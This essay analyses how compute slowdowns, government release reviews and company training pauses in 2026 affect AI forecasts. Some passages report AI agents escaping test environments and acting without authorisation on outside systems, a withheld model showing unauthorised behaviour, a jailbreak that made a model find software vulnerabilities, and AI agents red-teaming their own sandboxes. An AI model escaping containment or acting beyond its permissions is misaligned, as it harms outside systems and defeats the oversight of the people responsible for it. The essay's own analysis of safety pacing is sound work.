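A pause interrupts research while compute keeps growing. When compute growth slows instead, research continues, and the effects of the slowdown build up over time. In Gan's equation, if nobody pauses but compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six, takeoff takes 22.5 months. That is 4.5 months longer than in the original scenario, nearly as long as the delay from stopping research for a year at the start. If compute stops growing altogether at the Automated Coder, takeoff takes almost 32 months. These figures are also calculations from the published equation.

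Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the same question with data on METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the compute that OpenAI spent on research and training also grew at a steady rate. The forecast rests on a short chain of steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and so on both training compute and algorithms.
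2. Algorithms improve faster when companies spend more compute on experiments, though good ideas become harder to find.
3. After an adjustment period of some months, algorithmic progress grows in proportion to experiment compute.
4. Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test, and 95% after a correction for models that had too little training data for their size. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not treat the comparison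 as decisive because it covers only two families.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs to 2030, reported by the news site The Information. In that forecast, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. In this scenario, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

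Harder milestones are delayed longer. The milestone for one-week tasks at 50% reliability slips by two years and the one for one-month tasks by four, because AI reaches the easier milestone while compute is still growing quickly. If each increase in compute also yields less than the one before, as the flattening suggests, the one-week milestone slips by seven years instead of two.

The researchers call the scenario mainly illustrative, and its dates are a year old. Forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier. If AI is ahead of the 2025 trend, it will pass more milestones before compute growth slows, and the delays to those milestones will be shorter than projected in 2025.

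The model's most contestable assumption is that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. In the model, AI cannot speed up its own research by supplying more labour. This excludes a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before such an explosion. As a check, they also ran a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That version still leaves out AI researchers.

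The AI Futures Model includes them, and in some of its simulations progress speeds up even without new chips. A forecaster who gives weight to that outcome should expect a compute slowdown that comes early enough to delay the Automated Coder much more reliably than the progress that follows. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is mid-2028, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so on his forecast the slowdown would come too late to delay that milestone much.

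Compute growth may slow for commercial reasons, even if no rule limits it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Companies can buy chips within about half a year, but a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. At its past growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer lead times delay that to about 2035.

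One reason for the estimate is that investors want to see what a model earns before paying for the next expansion. Epoch AI acknowledges that they may have other ways to judge future returns. But if they wait for sales, a release delay postpones both the revenue and the evidence that persuades them to buy more chips.

A pause also causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. If compute doubles once a year throughout, the takeoff in Gan's equation lasts 22.5 months without a pause, and a 12-month pause at the start adds 6.8 months instead of 5.2. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore also expect slower catch-up after a pause.

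### The overhang argument against pauses

Opponents of a pause object that catching up could be dangerous as well as quick. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that realistic pauses would stop software work but not chip development, because chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If the pause ended all at once, companies could use the improvement immediately, and capabilities would jump. Belrose considers such jumps the main source of catastrophic risk, since they leave researchers little time to notice and correct faults.

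Ending the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubts governments would manage this carefully. Even if they did, the compute companies could legally use would grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. Existing models would also keep improving during the pause, because cheaper chips let a model try many answers to a problem and compare them.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a blog post drafted in August 2023, replies that a pause would reduce nearly everything that drives progress. Companies would invest less in chips, research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing work has to happen in sequence, so a company could not do it all at once when the pause ended. The post concludes that capabilities would not quickly return to where they would have been without the pause.

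Gan's equation can show how much the delay depends on investment. At Belrose's rate, chips improve only about 1.3-fold over one year, far below the fourfold growth in computing power that Gan assumes, and most of the difference has to come from companies buying more chips. If a company's spending on compute stays flat during a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, so that only better chips add to its capacity, and normal growth resumes afterwards, the end of takeoff slips by 10.5 months, twice the delay in Gan's scenario.

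Whether investment would fall depends on what the pause forbids. Under the AI Futures Project's full pause, companies would still earn revenue from customers and have reason to buy more chips, which they could switch to research as soon as the pause ended. A pause that reduced companies' income, or that investors expected to last for many years, would probably cut chip purchases and leave less overhang.

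Other technologies may be a poor guide to how a pause would affect AI. A reader commenting on an analysis of overhangs in other technologies by the research group AI Impacts suggests that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. Progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

Belrose's argument against pausing holds only if the faster progress after a pause does more harm than the pause does good. Gan tests the case least favourable to pausing, in which safety research during the pause achieves nothing. Even in this case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The compute gained during the pause takes the company through the later, more dangerous capability levels faster, so it spends less time operating dangerous models. A 12-month pause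 that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends the pause operating a model that is already dangerous.

This result assumes that the danger of advancing to a stronger model depends on the size of the advance and not on its speed. People who worry about an overhang reject this assumption. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, the rush after a pause could add risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favours a brief pause just before full deployment in many of the cases he models, but he also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

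*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that an overhang reduces the time available for work on advanced models only if companies use it up faster than they would have passed through the same capabilities without a pause. Someone who already expects a full-speed takeoff to last a year or two would therefore have to believe that companies could absorb the overhang within months. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start shortens the takeoff that follows from 18 months to about 11, which is a real loss of time but not a sudden jump.

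*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that an explosive takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability. The more compute a world has when it reaches that level, the worse its software can be, and the more room software has to improve during takeoff. A policy can therefore reduce one kind of overhang only by increasing another. Software is the largest overhang in the model, and companies use it up the fastest. If that is right, limiting compute before takeoff could slow the software part of takeoff, but the unused chips could cause a jump if the limit ended.

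A longer pause raises the risk of a jump, so the AI Futures Project worries more about overhangs under international agreements, which could last for years or decades, than under American rules. Compute left unused during an agreement could produce a very fast takeoff when the agreement broke down. The group's plan for an international agreement therefore includes a provision it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

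## Government review before release in 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice held up a frontier model that a company had already built. It made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, and asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 with a small group of customers. By July 9 the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Gan's equation deals with lost research time, but these delays mainly affected customers, so their effect on a milestone depends on how much AI progress relies on releasing models.

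### From the June order to the July releases

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out mandatory licences. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

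Events then moved faster than the framework:

- **June 9.** Anthropic released both models. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted partners working on cyber defence could use it.
- **June 12.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls. Officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an administration official told Axios for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.
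- **June 26.** The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but left the Fable 5 restrictions in place, as Fortune (2026) reported. On the same day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
- **June 30.** The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.
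- **July 9.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) records.

| Model and users | Held up from | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, some US organisations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Fable 5, general users | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6, general users | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

The Fable 5 figure is firm, because customers were already using the model when the order arrived. The GPT-5.6 figure assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on June 26. Stan reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff two days earlier that the government would approve access "customer by customer". But *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's own announcement, also attributes the phased release partly to the model's jump in capability,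 so the company might have staggered the launch for a few days anyway. Anthropic's own caution had already caused a longer delay than either intervention. It announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but judged it too dangerous for general use, and the public waited 63 days for Fable 5.

The suspension arose from a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had used to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, found the same vulnerabilities. Zvi, in *AI #173* (2026), thought a fix was impossible because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find the weakness. Anthropic's narrower remedy was to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The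 classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which makes the redeployed model slightly less useful.

Forecasters expected the suspension to last longer than it did. On June 18 the forecasting company FutureSearch put the median date for Fable 5's return at July 22, with an 80% range extending to the end of January 2027, according to *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Five days later FutureSearch moved the median to July 9. One case is weak evidence about future delays, but the width of the first range suggests how hard it is to predict when a delay will end if the end depends on negotiation.

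### How long could a review take?

The order's 30-day limit covers only the time before trusted partners receive the model, and general users get it later. If a government review took the full 30 days and the partner preview then lasted 13 days, as GPT-5.6's did, the public would wait 43 days. With the May draft's 90 days, the public would wait 103 days.

Some of that time can overlap with the company's own testing, but only if the government accepts an unfinished model. A review that starts when the model is ready for launch delays the release by its full length. If the company trains its next model during the review, the delays do not add up from one model to the next, and each release comes 43 days late.

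A voluntary scheme also does not stop the government from using other powers. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department imposed mandatory controls ten days after the June 2 order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A forecaster who relied on the order's text would have predicted no compulsory delay.

By August the agencies had a framework, but the White House did not publish it. Only a handful of companies attended when officials discussed it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). In September companies still did not know who would review the models or which ones the framework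 covered, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

### Did research inside the companies continue?

As OpenAI described it, the government's request concerned which customers got GPT-5.6 first. It did not stop OpenAI's own staff from using the model, so the 13-day delay affected only the release.

The June 12 order went further because it also delayed internal use by Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling the models for customers but did not mention whether its American staff kept access. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post that its writer labels low-confidence, claims that Anthropic had to suspend its own access too. That seems too strong, because some people must have been able to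 run Fable 5 while the models were off the market. During that time, Anthropic was comparing it with other models and building a safeguard for it, which government testers were trying out.

The forum post gives enough numbers for a rough estimate of the loss. It cites guesses that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. It also cites two estimates of how much Mythos sped up the company's research. Employees estimated about fourfold, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.55-fold. Staff could fall back on Opus 4.8, the next-best model.

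If half the staff lost access for 19 days and Opus 4.8 gave them half of the speedup, Greenblatt's estimate implies that their speed fell from 1.55 to 1.275 times normal. They would have lost 3.4 days of work, or 1.7 days averaged over the whole company. The employees' estimate gives an average loss of 3.6 days. If everyone had lost all AI help, the loss would have been about 7 days on Greenblatt's estimate and 14 on the employees'. The suspension therefore probably set Anthropic's research back by days, and even the largest of these losses is less than the 19 days that customers waited.

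These estimates leave out the work of satisfying the government. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. After the suspension, it promised to assign technical staff to government testing and to set aside "a significant compute allocation" for it. Testing needs little compute by the standards of a frontier company. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, counted in A100 chips, on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, or about seven hours on 100,000 such chips. Staff time is probably a larger burden than compute.

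Later releases show no obvious gap. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists the launch of another model, Sonnet 5, alongside the return of Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available on September 1. That was 12 weeks after Fable 5 first appeared. It is unknown whether Fable 5.1 would have come sooner without the suspension.

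### Indirect effects on capability

A release delay can still affect capability by indirect routes, and some of them speed it up.

**Revenue.** A company that cannot sell a model has less money for chips. The suspension lasted 19 days, about 5% of a year, so losing a fifth of its sales for that time would have cost Anthropic about 1% of annual revenue. If its compute had also fallen by 1%, the company would have been about four days behind, given METR's estimate that training compute grows 2.6-fold a year. In practice, Anthropic could borrow or raise the money, and most of its business ran on models that the order did not cover. FutureSearch did not change its forecast of Anthropic's May 2027 revenue, which remained at about $93 billion a year.

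Investors could have been a bigger problem for Anthropic than customers. FutureSearch lowered the chance that the company would go public before late May 2027 from 88% to 78%, because it would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product. Anthropic priced its IPO on November 18, about four weeks before the forecast's median date, so any effect on its funding had apparently faded by then.

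Chips that no longer serve customers can run experiments. But Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was short of capacity, and many Fable 5 users presumably moved to its other models, so the suspension may have freed few chips. If it had nevertheless raised research compute by 5%, then with Gan's exponent of one half, research would have run 2.5% faster, a gain of about half a day over the 19 days.

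OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still do normal work under the new safeguards, but around 20 companies reveal fewer problems than the general public would. Getting less feedback mostly delays improvements to the product and its filters. It affects capability only to the extent that OpenAI trains later models on what users do.

Suspending a model gives rivals less to copy, since developers can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that concern about Chinese access to the model lay behind the order. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be about seven months further behind if they could not learn from American work, but that estimate describes a lasting loss of access. A 19-day suspension can delay copying from one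 model by 19 days at most, and rivals had already had three days with Fable 5. Rivals also lose a research tool during a suspension, but the forum post notes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Fable 5 at machine-learning work so that competitors could not use it to speed up their own research.

This last route lengthens the leader's lead without changing when it reaches its own milestones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework does not cover Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. If review of an American model took long enough, an open Chinese model of the same strength might reach the public first.

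The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the suspension would have a "chilling effect" on research, since OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI released one ten days after that article, though under restrictions. An unclear rule could still discourage investment in larger models over a longer period, and a few months of releases can't rule that out.

The effects that can be estimated add up to a delay of a few days for the front-runner. Probably between zero and about a quarter of these release delays carried over into delays in capability, mostly because of the unusual clause on foreign staff.

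### Capability or economic impact

Many people who forecast AI catastrophe argue that regulation will slow the broad use of AI far more than it slows dangerous capabilities. A model can be dangerous as soon as it exists inside a company, because its developers may lose control of it or someone may steal it. Rules about sales, licences and replacing workers do not apply at that stage. A catastrophe could therefore come while people still do most of the work in the economy, even if AI could in principle do it.

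One objection to the first view is that a government can regulate chips as well as sales. Its supporters reply that chip rules are much harder to pass and that moderate ones would cause only short delays. A tax that doubled the price of AI chips would halve the compute a given budget buys. At METR's estimate of 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, that would set it back by about three months and slow research somewhat. Only drastic controls would cause a much longer delay. By the same arithmetic, cutting compute by 99% would set it back by nearly two years, not counting the further delay from lost experiments.

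The events of June mostly fit this view. The government restricted who could use a powerful model while training went on. But the export order also affected Anthropic's researchers, apparently as a side effect of a rule about nationality. Officials who use a tool designed for another purpose may slow research unintentionally.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a second position, that AI's economic effects follow adoption, which is slow in fields where mistakes can kill people, with or without new AI rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan presents their joint work and separates four stages: new methods such as language models, products built on them such as AI code editors, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work. He stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product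 is useful. A hospital has to test a system, train its staff and settle who is responsible for errors, and a few weeks' delay in releasing the underlying model adds little to the time this takes.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay criticising *AI as Normal Technology*, calls the idea of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" and argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. A two-week delay can matter in cyber defence even if the wider economy takes years to change, because defenders need to get a capability before attackers do. OpenAI similarly complained that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from defenders. The administration had the same concern but reached the opposite conclusion. An official told Axios that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

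Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to software, where adoption has been quick. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion in April, more than triple its level at the end of 2025, and its coding tool accounted for much of the growth. Programmers can switch to a better model within a day, so a release delay postpones their gains by almost the same amount of time. Hospitals need years to prepare to use AI, so the same delay may not postpone their gains.

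The table applies the 19-day suspension to four milestones, assuming that it leaves internal use alone.

| Milestone | Likely effect of a 19-day release delay |
|---|---|
| A company first has a model with the capability | Close to zero |
| The public can first use it | 19 days |
| Programmers widely use it | Up to 19 days |
| Hospitals use it after three years of preparation | Up to 19 days, under 2% of the wait, and less if they prepare with older models |

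Forecasters can easily confuse the first two milestones, because outsiders usually learn of a capability when a company releases the model that has it. A forecaster who dates milestones by public benchmarks would have seen Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 arrive late or become unavailable for a time, while work inside the companies went on much as before. Longer reviews would likewise make the trend in METR's time-horizon measurements appear to flatten, even if capabilities kept growing at the old rate.

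Zvi expects that if models stayed inside the companies for a year or more, those with access would outcompete everyone else, and the gap between capability and general use would widen with every generation. The lost revenue would also become large enough to slow training. FutureSearch expected Anthropic's best product to sell for $50 per million output tokens with a Fable-class model on the market and $25 without one. If a lasting ban halved revenue as well as price, and the company had to halve its compute to match, its effective compute would fall about three months behind, the same setback as from the chip tax. Its research would also slow for as long as the ban lasted.

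## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The government's interventions in June mostly kept finished models from customers. From July on, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own training, which can delay a capability as well as its release. Most of these pauses came after AI agents got out of test environments and took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems. The companies do not publish their training schedules, so the length of a pause is usually clearer than the delay it caused.

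### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

OpenAI first delayed internal use of its models. Immediately after the first incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then decided job by job what else could safely resume. OpenAI writes that the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

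OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. That training had resumed under tighter controls by August 18, when OpenAI disclosed the pause, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The company's largest planned RL run remained on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were also still on hold because OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and needed stricter security.

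OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests of its models' behavior, and it moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first. Even so, its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*.

Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI had also redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, the newsletter The Deep View reports. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers (inference is the computation a trained model does when it runs). Unlike a pause, the monitoring has no end date. If, for illustration, half of OpenAI's development compute needed monitoring, the company would get about 9% less research computing from the same chips. With Gan's exponent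 of one half, research would run about 5% slower and lose about a day and a half each month. After ten months, OpenAI would have lost as much research time to monitoring as to the two-week pause.

A second training pause came in September. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reported on September 28 that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models the week before. The company restarted on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the halt lasted at most 11 days. During that time, OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

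It is unclear whether the October restart included the large RL run that had been on hold since August. If it did, that run was on hold for at least 44 days, slightly longer than the six weeks Anthropic announced in November.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI also announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Better filters on users' requests would probably not have been enough, because the problem was the model's own behaviour.

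OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers who would have had GPT-6.1 at the end of September waited up to seven weeks for an improved Astra, but they then received a later version. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, customers missed only an intermediate model, but if fixing GPT-6.1 took staff and chips away from its successor, GPT-6.2 was late as well.

The training pauses allow a rough estimate of how much model releases were delayed. Together the pauses lasted up to 25 days, so GPT-6.2 would have been delayed by three to four weeks if its training had stopped for all of that time and researchers had no other useful work to do. The delay was probably shorter, because they could prepare data and test existing models in the meantime. In August, Altman said that new models were still due soon but that the pause would affect more distant releases, according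 to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Anthropic's pause and its January start

After two incidents reported in late July, Anthropic also paused training, stopping work on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

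Anthropic's delay affects an earlier stage. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will begin pre-training its next model in January instead of November. The essay's explanation, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision.

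Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller research projects have continued, and that Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The more than 100 employees now moving to safety work come from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, which do the most to advance the frontier. Dozens of their colleagues had already moved indefinitely. If any of these employees stay on safety work after January, capability research will be slower even once training has begun. Anthropic is also setting up new computing systems to protect model weights, according to Scripps News.

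Anthropic's six-week delay is a minimum, because Amodei says the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Forecasts should therefore allow for a longer wait, especially since Anthropic itself decides when that progress is sufficient.

Some reports confused this training delay with a release delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a pause in releasing the company's latest model. But the model that slipped by six weeks does not exist yet. Amodei's essay describes two other delays, neither with a stated length:

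- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect harmful requests.
- It delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The first delays release and the second delays internal use. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it lets a new frontier model help improve later ones.

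### What the public schedule shows so far

The table sets out which releases each delay could have moved.

| Delay | Length | Releases it could move |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, summer | 2 weeks | Models from autumn 2026 on |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run | At least 44 days if it ended on October 1 | A later model |
| OpenAI's training halt, September | Up to 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra and later models |
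| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | About 7 weeks until GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.1, and perhaps GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Several weeks | Models from autumn 2026 on |
| Anthropic's later start to pre-training | At least 6 weeks | A model due in 2027 |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | No end date | The next general release |

Anthropic's release dates show no obvious gap. After Fable 5.1 on September 1, it released Opus 5.5 on September 22, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. That is at least three launches in ten weeks, or about one every three weeks. On December 1, three weeks later, the 5.2 models were still the newest listed in its newsroom. The hold on general releases either began after November 9 or applied to other models, so it has not lasted long enough to be noticeable in the release dates.

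The delay to the next generation will take longer to appear. If "far from all" means that Anthropic will recover less than half of the six weeks, the next model will come three to six weeks late, assuming training starts in January. Even without the delay, a model whose pre-training began in November would probably not have been released before 2027. Anthropic has not named the model or given a launch date, so outsiders will have no planned date to compare with the actual one.

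Faster progress can also hide a delay. In an independent review, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago. Yet a model that arrives six weeks late may still beat a forecast based on last year's trend, so the forecaster may notice only the acceleration.

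### Is six weeks substantial?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading companies are close together. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, which is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. It is also an eighth to a quarter of the six-to-twelve-month lead he estimates American companies have over Chinese ones.

These comparisons measure how much Anthropic loses competitively. The effect on the date of a milestone can be much smaller. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the later start to pre-training delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this slightly underestimates the true delay. With a 42-day delay, two to three days is a pass-through of roughly 0.05 to 0.07.

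Lifland's result is compatible with Amodei's expectation that Anthropic will recover far less than the whole delay, because Amodei is describing the start of the next generation and Lifland a later point that depends on everything the company learns along the way. Effective compute also keeps growing during the delay. At the 13-fold yearly rate in METR's simpler model, a run of the same length that begins six weeks later has about a third more effective compute. The January model could therefore be stronger than the November one would have been, and later models could recover more of the lost time.

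In Gan's equation, the delay from a pause depends heavily on how much research continues. If a company stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of an 18-month takeoff, takeoff would end about 15 days late, roughly six times the delay in Lifland's result, where only pre-training waits. Anthropic's true delay may lie between the two, because the company also moved capability researchers to other work. That transfer could matter more than the change of date if it lasts well beyond January.

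### The sceptics' case

Critics doubt that the pauses hurt the companies much. Tech Trenches points out that the models Anthropic needed for its sales that quarter arrived on schedule, while a training run and the general release of some newer models were delayed. It contrasts the six weeks with the four months from February to June when Anthropic held back Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

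Another doubt is whether the pauses interrupted training that would otherwise have happened. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training regardless. In that case the pause would be part of the normal cycle and would not delay any milestone. Yicai's article reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI, that a company could describe a disappointing training run as a safety pause. Another commenter on the post replies that an employee would probably expose such a pretence at Anthropic. But a company could truthfully announce a pause and still lose little time because it overlapped with other work.

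Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on November 30, but the stock joined a set of global indexes that day, which obliged index funds to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the announced delay.

Critics also object that rivals carried on. Google did keep releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family from mid-October to November 18. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. But during those weeks OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2, although both had paused training earlier in the year. Companies can release models during a training pause because those models have already been through most of their training.

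Google's launches therefore show that it was not generally holding back finished models, but they are little evidence of how much ground it gained on Anthropic. It gains the full six weeks only if it trains through the winter without a comparable pause, and the resulting models will appear in 2027. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimates that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic are about as far apart as before, and both are later than they would have been.

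Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Such pacing would also help forecasters, who now learn of most pauses after they have begun, from the company that decides when they end. Forecasters have to guess how often pauses will recur and how much work continues during them.

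## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period bars a company's researchers from using each new model to develop stronger ones until a set number of days has passed. The 2026 training pauses, by contrast, were single events, and the company that called each one decided when it ended. A waiting period is an internal-use delay, and its effect depends on how much the newest model would have sped up the research.

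### Three versions of the rule

In his November 30 essay, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad range of activities in which AI models help improve the next generation of models. He considers it unremarkable that models write code for filtering training data, which AI companies have had them do for years. He thinks it would be dangerous if a future model built its successor, and that successor the next, with no human involvement.

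Amodei wants the law to draw a line between these extremes. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The proposal exempts safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The idea is new to his policy writing, as his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, listed mandatory testing and a government power to block deployment, but no waiting period.

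Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period on itself. It covers only work that improves the capabilities of future models, so safety researchers can use a new model immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei argues even a short wait stops a new model from immediately helping to build its successor.

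The AI Futures Project proposed the strictest version in August, one of its four options for the US government. It would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. On December 1, 2026, that would have meant models finished by March 1. Anthropic was already using an early version of Mythos Preview in late February, so that model would have been a borderline case, and the company's researchers probably couldn't have used any of its successors.

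| Rule | Who would impose it | Length of wait | Exempt work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | The company itself | 14 days | Safety work |
| Amodei's proposed law | Government | 60–90 days at first | Safety work |
| AI Futures Project's model-age limit | Government | Nine months after training ends | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |

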